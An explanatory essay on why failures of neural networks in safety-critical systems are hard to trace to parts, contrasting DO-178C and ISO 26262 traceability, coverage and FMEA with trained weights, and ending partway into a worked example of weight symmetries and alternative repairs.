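# Learned and engineered design in safety-critical systems, and why AI failures are hard to attribute to parts of a model

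## How engineered software is traced and how a neural network is trained

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors, are systems whose malfunction can injure people, damage property or harm the environment. For decades, engineers have written the software in these systems so that every function can be traced to a recorded decision. In this approach, called engineered design, they record what each function must do and how the program will do it, and an inspector can read both decisions beside the code. The developers of a neural network instead choose a structure and a body of example data. An optimisation procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the examples well enough. Nobody decides the value of any individual weight. The phrase "stochastic design" has no settled definition in engineering, but here it means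 a design whose behaviour comes from optimising on sampled data from a random start rather than from decisions about each function.

After an accident, an investigator can often trace a failure in engineered software to one line of code or one sentence in a requirements document. If the failure is in a learned component (a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour came from training), it is much less clear what the investigator should look for.

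### Down and up the V

Engineers usually draw the development of safety-critical software as a letter V. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the V with requirements and design down the left branch, implementation at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right branch. Verification checks that the engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks that they built the right system. The process is meant to catch mistakes early, because a mistake found late costs far more to fix than one found during requirements analysis.

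To illustrate the steps, suppose a car has a radar and a buzzer that must sound when a collision is less than 2.5 seconds away. Carmakers have their own standard, ISO 26262, but aviation vocabulary fits well enough here. The project's documents might contain the following.

| Step | Collision-alert example |
|---|---|
| System requirement SYS-4 | The car warns the driver of an imminent collision in time to brake. |
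| High-level requirement HLR-12 | The software sounds the buzzer whenever the time to impact is below 2.5 seconds. |
| Architecture | One module picks out the object ahead, one calculates the time to impact, one controls the buzzer. |
| Low-level requirement LLR-30 | Discard objects that are standing still, so that signs and bridges do not set off the buzzer. |
| Low-level requirement LLR-31 | Time to impact is distance in metres divided by closing speed in metres per second. If the closing speed is zero, return 99 seconds. |
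| Low-level requirement LLR-32 | Sound the buzzer when the closing speed is above zero and the time to impact is below 2.5 seconds. |
| Code for LLR-32 | `if (closing_speed > 0 && time_to_impact < 2.5) buzzer_on();` |

Most of the designing happens in the step from high-level to low-level requirements. In an Electronic Design interview, *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, a certification practitioner, describes high-level requirements as statements of how the software should behave at its boundary with the rest of the system. They need not reflect the program's structure, but low-level requirements do. In *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) cite the aviation standard's definition of a low-level requirement as one from which source code "can be directly implemented without further information". LLR-32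 meets this definition, but HLR-12 does not, since a programmer who had only HLR-12 would still have to work out what "time to impact" means and where the number comes from. Engineers need an architecture to get from HLR-12 to LLR-32, because they can split up a requirement only after they have split up the function.

The right branch of the V covers testing, which goes back up through these levels. A tester first checks the buzzer module against LLR-32 by giving it a distance of 24 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. That leaves 2.4 seconds to impact, so the buzzer should sound. Testers then check the assembled software against HLR-12, and finally someone drives a real car at a foam target to see whether the car meets SYS-4.

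### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the standard aviation regulators use to judge airborne software. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issue it jointly. The first version appeared in 1982, and the committee behind the present one finished work in November 2011, according to *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). The standard sorts software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft, using five levels that run from Level A, which has the most demanding objectives, to Level E, which has none.

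Traceability is the practice of recording links between requirements, design, code and tests so that an engineer can follow them in both directions. Aravantinos and Diehl give the simple example of a source-code comment, placed above a function, that contains the identifier of the requirement behind that function. Engineers usually write these comments by hand. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own staff, states that the links must run both ways and must extend to test cases, test procedures and test results.

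Tracing in each direction catches a different kind of mistake. An engineer who traces down from HLR-12 and finds no code learns that the requirement was never implemented. An engineer who traces up from a routine that mutes the buzzer in the showroom may find no requirement for it. The FAA guide calls such a routine extraneous code, meaning code that traces to no system or software requirement. The developers have to account for it.

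Some low-level requirements legitimately have no parent, though. HLR-12 contains nothing about stationary objects or 99 seconds; both came from design decisions. DO-178C calls such requirements "derived requirements", and developers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because nobody at a higher level has considered them yet.

Then there is coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, is insistent that this is an analysis and not a kind of testing. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and then look at which parts of the code ran. Code that no requirements-based test reaches may point to a missing test, or it may be doing something that nobody asked for. The demand rises with the software level:

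- At Level D the standard requires no coverage of the code's structure.
- Level C requires statement coverage: every statement runs at least once. For the line in the table, the test at 24 metres and 10 metres per second is enough.
- Level B requires decision coverage: every decision comes out both true and false. A second test at 26 metres, or 2.6 seconds, keeps the buzzer silent and completes the pair.
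- Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC: tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes a third test, with the object 24 metres away and receding at 10 metres per second. The calculated time is then −2.4 seconds, which is below 2.5, and only the check on closing speed keeps the buzzer quiet.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) was a compromise, because the committee wanted tests to explore the logic of Level A software fully but accepted that trying every combination of conditions was impractical. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests can satisfy MC/DC.

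Traceability proves less than it may seem to. Aravantinos and Diehl treat a trace as a pragmatic substitute for an argument. It forces people to think about why a piece of code exists, but it is not a formal justification. Holloway and Graydon set out to rewrite DO-178C as an explicit argument from evidence to conclusion, and they repeatedly found that neither the standard nor its supporting documents explained why meeting a given group of objectives should be enough. Traceability is easier to defend as a diagnostic tool, because people can observe it working.

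### Following a missed alert back

Suppose a car is gaining on a slow van at 10 metres per second. When the van is 22 metres ahead, the time to impact is 2.2 seconds, but the buzzer stays silent. The engineer starts at HLR-12, which the car has violated, and follows the links down. The recorded data show that the software detected the van and calculated 2.2 seconds, so the modules behind LLR-30 and LLR-31 worked correctly. That leaves the buzzer module. LLR-32 specifies 2.5 seconds, but a programmer mistyped one digit in the line of code linked to it, which reads `time_to_impact < 1.5`.

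The tests should have caught this fault, so the engineer checks them too. The links from LLR-32 lead to two test cases, one at 12 metres and one at 30, both at 10 metres per second, which give times of 1.2 and 3 seconds. The faulty line produces the right answer in both, and together they achieve full decision coverage. Coverage shows that the tests exercised a line, but not that the line is right. The engineer therefore corrects the digit and adds a test close to the limit.

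Suppose instead that the van has broken down and is stationary in the lane, and the buzzer never sounds. This time every line of code matches its low-level requirement and every test passes. The engineer traces the failure to LLR-30, which requires the programmer to discard stationary objects. HLR-12 makes no such exception, so the error is in LLR-30. Because LLR-30 is a derived requirement, the engineer can also ask whether the developers gave it to the safety assessors and, if they did, why none of the assessors objected.

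The mistake may also lie higher, in the requirement itself. If drivers on a wet road need three seconds to stop, a buzzer that sounds at 2.5 seconds meets HLR-12 and the car still hits the van. Holloway and Graydon note that when high-level requirements are a poor refinement of the system requirements, software can satisfy them perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function. DO-178C has a limited defence against a wrong requirement from above. Holloway explains that the standard assumes a separate safety process has already supplied every requirement that safety needs, so it concentrates on correctness.

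The links remain useful after the diagnosis. In its handbook for software projects, NASA describes test engineers tracing upward from a failed test and also recommends using traces to work out what a change will affect. If the carmaker raises the limit in HLR-12 to three seconds, engineers can follow the links to LLR-32, one line of code and a handful of tests.

### Faults, failures and wear

Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures, though ordinary speech often does not. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions from an international vocabulary of systems and software engineering. An error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the defect that an error leaves in the software. A failure is an event in which the system does not perform a required function,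 or does not perform it within its specified limits. The programmer made an error by typing 1 instead of 2, the wrong digit in the code was a fault, and the silence at 22 metres was a failure. The fault may have been in the car for years before any failure occurred, because it causes one only when the time to impact is between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds.

Failures come in two kinds, and engineers respond to each differently. One kind is random hardware failure, such as when vibration cracks a solder joint in the buzzer or radiation damages a chip. Nobody can predict which car will have one or when, but engineers can measure how often they happen across many cars, and can repair the car by fitting an identical new part.

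Software does not wear out. Every car with that version contains the wrong digit from the day it leaves the factory, and replacing the software with an identical copy would bring back the same fault. Such a failure is systematic, which means it has a definite cause that, in the words of ISO 26262 cited by Khlaaf, "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of documentation or some other relevant factor. Software failures that seem random are systematic too. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same stored value at the same moment. Tiny differences in timing determine whether the failure occurs on a given day, but the cause is a design defect that remains until someone redesigns the access.

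For this reason, engineers use more rigorous development methods for software whose failure could do more harm. They don't establish its safety by measuring how often it breaks down at random, as they would for a relay. DO-178C's levels are one scheme for deciding how rigorous the methods must be.

### How training sets the weights

If the carmaker replaces the radar with a camera, the software must turn an image into a distance. No programmer knows how to specify that as a list of low-level requirements, so the carmaker trains a neural network to do it.

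A neural network is a long calculation made of simple repeated steps. Each unit, or neuron, takes a set of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs of the next. For example, a network might take in pixel values and output an estimated distance. The code for this calculation is short, and training does not change it. As Aravantinos and Diehl observe, training produces values in memory.

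To set those values, the engineers first gather training images of vehicles, each labeled with the true distance. They choose a loss function, a formula that turns the network's errors on the data into a single number, such as the average squared difference between the estimated and true distances. Then they start the network with small random weights and let an algorithm adjust them step by step to reduce the loss. The starting weights are random because if all the neurons in a layer began with identical weights, they would ordinarily receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another.

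The standard algorithm is gradient descent. For each weight, it calculates the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η · dL/dw, where w is the weight, L is the loss, and η (the learning rate) is a small number that sets the step size.

A network with a single weight, w, illustrates this. Its estimate is w times the input. If the input is 2, the true distance is 10 metres and w starts at a random value of 3, the estimate is 6 and the loss, which is the squared error, is 16. The slope is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, w increases by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 3.8. The estimate rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 4.28, and further steps bring it closer to 5, where the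 estimate is exact.

A real network differs from this mainly in scale. According to the National Academies, it has millions or billions of parameters. Training adjusts all of them at every step. The training data push them in conflicting directions, and the algorithm rarely finds a setting with zero loss. Even a network with zero loss on its training images would not be guaranteed to produce the correct output for an image from the road.

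People still make many decisions when developing a neural network. Aravantinos and Diehl list the artefacts that engineers deliver, including the labelled data, the architecture (how many layers, and how they connect) and what they call the learning configuration, which covers the loss function, the learning rate and the software and hardware versions. Engineers hold back part of the data for validation and testing. They check the trained network against a validation set, change the architecture or the configuration, and retrain until the results satisfy them. They use a separate test set only at the end, to measure the final quality. All these choices can be recorded, but the record won't contain a decision about any individual weight. People disagree about whether a learned component therefore lacks a traceable design.

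### What is random about it

People who call neural networks "stochastic" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for an investigator.

Training a neural network involves chance. The initial weights are random, and some techniques switch off random neurons during training. Most training also processes the data in small random batches instead of all at once, which is why the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore include the seeds in the learning configuration, along with the training set and the architecture, so that a complete configuration should determine the trained network uniquely. In practice, a repeat run can still give a different result, because processors working in parallel may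 add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

Chance may also play a part when the network is in use. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can receive different answers. An operator can remove this random choice by setting the program to always take the most probable word. A network that estimates distance from an image typically has no such random step.

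The third meaning concerns the task. HLR-12 requires the buzzer to sound below 2.5 seconds, which covers every case. Nobody can write such a rule for what counts as a van in a picture, so engineers specify the task by examples. According to the National Academies, a learning component is specified by a set of training examples instead of the written functional specification that other components have, and that set is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Success is then measured as a rate. Aravantinos and Diehl note that a neural network, unlike classical software, cannot be expected to pass every test. The National Academies contrast an error rate of 5 per cent, which counts as excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion envisaged in safety standards for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because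 errors per image and failures per hour of operation are different units, but no plausible conversion would close the gap. Standards bodies have only begun to work out how to certify learning components.

Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, a network that doesn't sample its outputs is in principle deterministic, so the same image gives the same distance, apart from possible small rounding differences between machines. Khlaaf writes of the "non-deterministic behavior" of machine-learning models, which is fair for models that sample their outputs but true of other networks only in the loose sense that people can't foresee what they will do. If the camera network puts a van at 60 metres when it is 20 metres away, an investigator who has the stored image and the same weights can reproduce the mistake. Replacing the network with an identical copy would not fix it, just as an identical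 copy did not fix the mistyped digit.

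## The argument that a learned component has no traceable design

Nobody disputes that a team can write down its training data, its loss function and its random seeds. People disagree about whether those records amount to a design in the sense that matters after a failure, when an engineer wants to get from a broken requirement to whatever was supposed to carry it out. The case that they don't has four premises:

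1. Engineers can trust traced software because its design settles its behaviour. Someone who understands the design, and has checked that the code matches it, knows what the program will do.
2. The design of a learned component settles how the component learns, but not what it learns.
3. The tasks that engineers give to neural networks usually can't be broken down into low-level requirements.
4. Nobody can recover the missing requirements by reading the finished weights.

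If all four hold, a requirement such as "estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead to within a metre" can be traced to the network as a whole but not to any part of it.

### How good the premises are

The first two premises come from Khlaaf. Software engineers build confidence in a program with methods such as static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal verification (proving that code has a stated property). She points out that these methods rest on the assumption that people can determine what a system does from how they designed and built it. In her view, that assumption fails for machine learning, because the design of a model determines "how it learns, but not what it will learn".

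If the carmaker keeps the distance network's architecture, loss function and learning rate, but trains it on the same photographs labelled with each vehicle's weight, the network will estimate weight instead. An inspector who had read every line of the training program could not tell which of the two networks the program would produce.

One objection is that the data are part of the design too. Khlaaf more or less accepts this, since she wants formal methods to extend to data lineage, the record of where data came from and what people did to them. A design that includes the data and the seeds does in principle determine what the network learns, but people can only find out what that is by running the training. Nobody can work out from 100,000 labelled photographs and a learning rate that the network will misjudge white vans at dusk. Khlaaf's premise therefore holds as a claim about what people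 can learn by inspecting a design, which is what matters to an investigator.

Aravantinos and Diehl defend the premise about low-level requirements by arguing that if engineers could split "recognise pedestrians" into smaller functions and write a precise requirement for each, they could program those functions by hand. Engineers turn to networks where such attempts have failed, as in computer vision, where networks outperformed decades of human engineering. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute this difficulty to the tasks, not to neural networks as such. Their argument is slightly incomplete, because a team might also train a network for a task it could have programmed, for instance to save memory.

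They also supply the premise about reading the weights. In 2018 they wrote that it is impossible, "at least as of today", to interpret the role of one particular neuron. Experiments could overturn this premise more easily than the other three, although there are mathematical reasons to doubt that a single weight has a fixed meaning.

### What a trace could point to instead

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that the usual traces fail for networks and look for replacements. Low-level requirements give a programmer everything needed to write the code. For a network, the training software does the programmer's job, so they replace these requirements with everything the training software needs.

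| Conventional item | Replacement for a network |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training set, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code for running the network, plus the weight values |
| High-level tests | Validation and test sets |
| Low-level tests | None |

The replacement fits the aviation standard's definition but is much less useful. A person can read LLR-32, the requirement for the buzzer, and see that a line of code is wrong, but can't tell from reading a training set that a weight is wrong.

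Some of the proposed traces are record-keeping. They link the weights to the version of the training set that produced them, and the architecture in the finished product to the architecture used during training. These links are useful because teams easily lose track of which version of a dataset they used.

Linking a requirement to the training data is harder. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban context, every picture in the set is urban, so linking them all to that requirement doesn't explain why any particular picture is there. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document they call a domain coverage model, which breaks "urban" down into categories such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture traces to a category, and each category traces to the requirement. A category is probably too broad if too many pictures trace to it, and too narrow if too few do. Engineers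 may be unable to choose the right level of detail until they have seen the data, in which case they have to write part of the requirement afterwards.

An anonymous reviewer objected that none of this gives any confidence that the trained network will meet its requirement. The reviewer was right, because the links show why a picture is in the training set but not what the network learned from it.

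Aravantinos and Diehl also consider linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could generate these links automatically, but a reviewer who followed one would find a number and some photographs, and could not judge whether the photographs justify the number. Engineers have a similar problem with automatically generated code, though they can at least read the code.

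Aravantinos and Diehl recommend tracing the engineers' decisions. Engineers arrive at an architecture largely by trial and error, so they should link each new version of the network to the previous version and to that version's score on an agreed metric. A reviewer can then check that each change was an improvement. The metric should suit the application; for example, it might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse. In conventional development the history doesn't matter, because the final documents have to fit together however the team arrived at them.

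The paper openly describes how a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming to have got it right first time. Requiring everyone to start from a catalogue of approved simple networks would stop this, but the developer could still hide every version between the first and the last. Inspectors could then limit each change to, say, one extra layer, but some networks don't improve until they have gained several layers. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer praised the link between versions and scores, while another called the work immature and complained that it offered no concrete metric or evaluation. That complaint is fair, since the paper contains no trial on a real project.

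Suppose a team has kept all these traces, and its network estimates that a stationary white van is 60 metres away when it is 20 metres away. The engineers look up "stationary van" in the domain coverage model and find only twelve pictures, which is a useful clue. The version history shows that version 14 had a lower average error than version 13. The engineers cannot determine from either record why the network misjudged this van, or whether it would still have done so with 500 more pictures.

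In a short contribution to the workshop volume *Grand Challenges of Traceability* by Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2017), Borg, Englund and Durán considered a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians and uses a neural network to recognise them. They asked whether the requirement should be traced to specific parts of the network or to the training examples, such as a million pictures of people crossing. They left the question open and added another possible endpoint, a "safety cage" of other software built around the network, which would at least be something that people designed.

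In the same volume, Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people repeated real programming tasks on two existing projects, half with traceability links and half without. With the links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. The tasks were changes to ordinary code, so the experiment can't show whether a list of photographs or a version history would help as much.

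### ISO 26262, clause by clause

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives a more exact account of how much a learned component loses. Salay and Czarnecki judged whether each requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, could apply to machine learning. They used the 2011 edition, which recommends 83 software methods and assumes throughout that people write programs. Their judgments vary considerably from clause to clause.

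| What the clauses cover | Salay and Czarnecki's verdict |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Generally not applicable |
| Specifying the safety requirements | Partly applicable, because the specification will be incomplete |
| Detecting and handling errors in the architecture | Applicable |
| Design principles for units of code, such as limiting pointers | Not applicable |
| Testing of units | Generally applicable, with some methods adapted |
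| Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise | Not directly applicable, though similar measures exist for networks |
| Verifying units against their design | Generally applicable, but only if people can interpret the model |

Salay and Czarnecki trace most of the trouble to the lack of a complete specification and to people's inability to interpret the finished model. They estimated the effect by calculating a weighted share of the recommended methods that would remain usable at each of the standard's four risk levels, then averaging the four scores. The score for a risk level is ΣC·R / ΣR, where R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't.

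| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but people cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

Verification here includes walking through a design with colleagues and checking it against the specification. Without a specification, half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer work. Opacity rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but very few of the testing methods. These figures are rough because they depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods still work. Each figure also covers only one obstacle, whereas a pedestrian detector normally is opaque and lacks a specification.

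Salay and Czarnecki read the standard's testing clauses as treating every failed software test as serious at all risk levels, because programmers can eliminate errors on inputs they know about. Hardware gets more leeway because nobody can eliminate random breakdowns. A network normally fails some of its tests, so its developers break a rule that conventional programmers can meet. A network may also pass a test for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki would therefore require developers to establish why each test passed or failed, which again raises the problem of interpreting the network.

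They propose new requirements for datasets, training and the choice of model, rather than concluding that carmakers should give up on machine learning. They think the standard's approach can work for learned components only if both obstacles are dealt with.

### Whether a critical function needs an understood design

For the most critical functions, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a numerical answer to the objection that we may not need to understand a network's design if it passes enough tests.

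Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If engineers test a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another n hours. Showing by testing alone that an airliner meets the requirement would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

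Understanding the design greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose engineers have examined how the system works and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical result that n hours of testing without a failure then make another 10n hours without one likely. When the first few aircraft enter service, the manufacturer needs confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours of flight, so 10,000 hours of testing is enough, which takes a little over a year on a single machine. Experience from those flights then supports confidence in the next, larger number of flight hours.

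On this account, a team that can't examine a network's design lacks the prior confidence it needs for a feasible amount of testing to be enough. The argument is weakest at the 95 per cent figure, which is a judgement about how well the examination works. Holloway and Graydon had trouble finding out why DO-178C's objectives should be enough, which suggests that this judgement is hard to justify even for ordinary software. Even so, airliners have a very good safety record, and learned components have no comparable record in safety-critical functions.

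Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should trust the learned parts of a critical system as little as possible, a position they call the dependability perspective. In this approach, simpler components guard the network, and engineers assure those components by conventional means. For example, a programmed radar check could override the camera network whenever their outputs about a van conflict. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain pedigree in much the same way.

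They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, whose supporters seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. They complain that these supporters often fail to assess the possible harms realistically or to consider how much confidence those harms call for. But they don't dismiss the perspective, because a guard for a self-driving car has to detect what is on the road and often can't do that without machine learning of its own. They therefore describe a spectrum between the two perspectives and expect real systems to fall along it. Someone at the trustworthiness end can agree that a network has no traceable design but deny that it needs one.

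In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that the statistical foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She cites Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who holds that machine learning breaks the V-model because it replaces rigorous checks between levels with probabilities. Shaw wants engineers to state how much confidence each property of a system requires and to record where their confidence comes from. The same record could then include a measured error rate and a mathematical proof, clearly marked as different kinds of evidence.

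In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Traditionally, engineers break a claim about the whole system into claims about its components and support those with proofs and test results. Lee and colleagues write that arguments relying on traceability or component-level understanding "cannot be fully applied" to large neural networks, whose developers discover many of their capabilities only after training. They add that evaluators often have no agreed right answer to compare outputs with, and that a supplier may change a model without telling the system's owner.

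The supplier problem has little to do with learning, because a company that rents ordinary software over the internet has it too. The problem specific to learned components is that the safety argument can't extend to their internal parts. Lee and colleagues instead propose maintaining links between the risks developers have identified, the controls they have put in place and the test results, which leaves the inside of the model out of the chain.

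### Looking for faults one part at a time

Khlaaf separately objects to failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a popular way of finding faults. Engineers using FMEA ask how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. For the collision buzzer, they might note that a solder joint could crack and silence the buzzer, and that a self-test at start-up would reveal the problem.

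This works for the solder joint because it has a known function and engineers have measured how often such joints crack. Khlaaf argues that it suits software badly, since software failures are systematic. Engineers who concentrate on parts also miss failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. Software versions of FMEA exist, but she says they typically apply to low-level devices such as programmable controllers. It is hard even to begin an FMEA on a neural network, because an engineer cannot say how a particular weight could fail when nobody gave that weight a function.

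Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, supports a version of FMEA that analyses the steps in making a model rather than the model's internal parts. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment, and lists ways each step could go wrong. If a team collects its data late, for instance, the seasons may have changed and the model will learn from outdated scenes. If the clocks on a camera and a radar disagree, the combined data will be inconsistent. The team rates each problem for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings to decide what to fix first.

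This method answers part of Khlaaf's objection. "Collect data" has a purpose that people chose, and a team can sensibly ask how often it collects data late. The steps are also recorded decisions, so an investigator could trace a failure back to one of them. But to rate the severity of a late dataset, the team has to know how the dataset will affect the finished network's behaviour, and Khlaaf's main point is that inspection can't establish this. A network can also misjudge a van even when every step of its development went well. The method is useful for preventing known mistakes in development, but it doesn't address her doubts about analysing the network itself.

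### Conventional software also fails without a faulty part

Defenders of learned components can reply that critics are comparing networks with an ideal. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between components that are all working correctly, and their examples include airliner crashes, nuclear accidents and banking failures.

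Shaw retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson first described forty years ago, in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought this meant software values such as a valve setting. A fault occurred just after the computer opened the catalyst valve, so the program held the valve open and the reactor overheated. Shaw also observes that the reasons for many design decisions exist only in people's heads, and that documents go out of date. An investigator of ordinary software may therefore find far less than the full chain of links that a standard describes.

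This reply refutes the claim that engineers can trace every failure of conventional software to a part. It doesn't show that learned and conventional components are alike, because in the reactor case an investigator could rule out the code. The investigator could read the program, establish that it did what its programmers intended, and then find two words in the requirement that people had understood differently. An investigator can tell whether a neural network as a whole was at fault by comparing its output with the right answer, but can't normally rule out one part of the network and keep looking in the rest. The argument against learned components therefore still holds as a claim about which parts investigators can rule out.

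If a car crashes because a correct distance estimate and a correct braking program interact badly, it makes no difference that one of them was learned. Bloomfield and Rushby still focus on failures of the learned parts, because they consider these parts unreliable enough to cause significant trouble on their own.

### A fixed network is deterministic

A network that doesn't sample its outputs is deterministic once its weights are fixed. An engineer could print a complete causal record of every multiplication and addition that led from the photograph of the van to the estimate of 60 metres. Many critics nevertheless rely on the idea that networks are unpredictable in the way dice are. Schmitt and colleagues contrast networks with deterministic software, and Lee and colleagues write that traditional safety cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs.

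The critics' point about dice does not hold, at least for networks like this one, but their main argument does not depend on randomness. Its premises are about what people can learn from a design, and a fixed calculation can be just as opaque as a random one.

Once the engineer had found the mistyped digit in the buzzer code, it was obvious which other cases would fail. Replaying the van photograph reproduces the network's mistake, but an engineer can't tell from the replay alone whether the network would also misjudge a grey van, or the same van an hour later. The printout of the arithmetic explains the output in one sense, but no step in it corresponds to a requirement that the step could have broken.

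### Some learned functions do have a full specification

The premise that networks take on tasks nobody can specify holds for recognizing pedestrians, but not in general. A team may train a network to imitate a calculation that the team has already defined completely. For example, the networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, replace a large table of advice. Testers can look up the right answer for every input to such a network.

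Salay and Czarnecki would restrict these cases. Their first new requirement is that developers must program a component rather than train it if a programmed one can acceptably meet the safety requirement. They give "detect obstacles within 10 metres" as an example, since sensors and ordinary signal processing can do this, whereas nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Sometimes the obstacle detector is enough, because a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians. It isn't enough if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

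Even the pedestrian detector can have a partial specification. Let F(x) be the detector's answer for an image x. Salay and Czarnecki describe three kinds of rule:

- A necessary condition is something that must be true of every pedestrian: if F(x) = yes, then the object is less than 8 feet tall.
- A sufficient condition guarantees a pedestrian: if the object has a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, and is standing up, then F(x) = yes. Someone in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition but is still a pedestrian.
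- An invariant is a change that should make no difference: F(g(x)) = F(x), where g might move the picture one pixel to the right or add snow.

Each rule covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set can do. Developers can use the rules to choose data, shape the training or check the network's output while the car is moving. But to apply the rule about heads and legs to a grid of pixels, a program has to find heads and legs, and nobody can fully specify those either.

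So this reply refutes the premise about specifications completely in some cases and partly in others. Going by the percentages from ISO 26262, with a full specification 97 per cent of the recommended testing methods remain usable for a model that people can't interpret, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods do. Testers would know for certain that a network had given the wrong answer, and what the right one was, but they still couldn't trace the requirement to a line of code and correct it, as the engineer did with the buzzer. They would most likely retrain the network, which can change every weight, and then have to repeat tests it had already passed.

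## Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

Part of the difficulty of interpreting a single weight is mathematical, and no tool will remove it. Different sets of weights can describe the same network, and engineers can correct the same wrong answer by changing different weights. Better tools may still eventually show what a particular neuron does.

### Reordering and rescaling

Suppose an engineer swaps two neurons in a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output) of the camera network, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. The next layer then adds up the same products in a different order, so the network still outputs the same distance for every photograph. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), so ten neurons have 3,628,800, all of which compute the same function. A change to the weights that doesn't change the function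 is called a symmetry.

Reordering is only limited evidence against the idea that a weight has a meaning, because a weight could move and keep its meaning. But it does mean that a weight's position in the file carries no information, so weight number 4,071 in one network does not correspond to weight number 4,071 in a retrained copy. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that search for a matching order before merging two separately trained networks.

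Rescaling is more serious. Many networks use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. Doubling the input therefore doubles the output. If w is the weight going into a neuron, v is the weight coming out and a is any positive number, then

v · ReLU(w · x) = (v / a) · ReLU(a · w · x).

An incoming weight of 0.3 followed by an outgoing weight of 2 has the same effect as 300 followed by 0.002, so no test of the network's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two pairs. An engineer who finds a weight of 300 therefore can't interpret its size without looking at the weights around it.

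*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries found in other designs. Language models have a particularly large symmetry in attention, the mechanism that calculates how much each word should draw on every other word. Part of that calculation depends on two tables of weights only through their product, so an engineer can multiply one table by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the other. If the matrix has 64 rows and 64 columns, the engineer can choose its 4,096 numbers almost freely, and most choices change every entry in both tables without changing the model's output.

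### Four repairs for one wrong answer

Symmetries concern networks that behave identically. Someone assigning blame has a further problem, because several repairs can cure the same failure and then behave differently elsewhere. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show this:

f(x) = v1 · ReLU(w1 · x) + v2 · ReLU(x + b)

Training has set w1 = 2, b = 1 and v1 = v2 = 1. The constant b is also a weight, but the network adds it instead of multiplying by it. At x = 1 each neuron contributes 2, so f is 4. If the right answer is 6, changing any one of the four weights is enough to produce it.

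| Change | f(1) | f(0) | f(2) | f(−1) |
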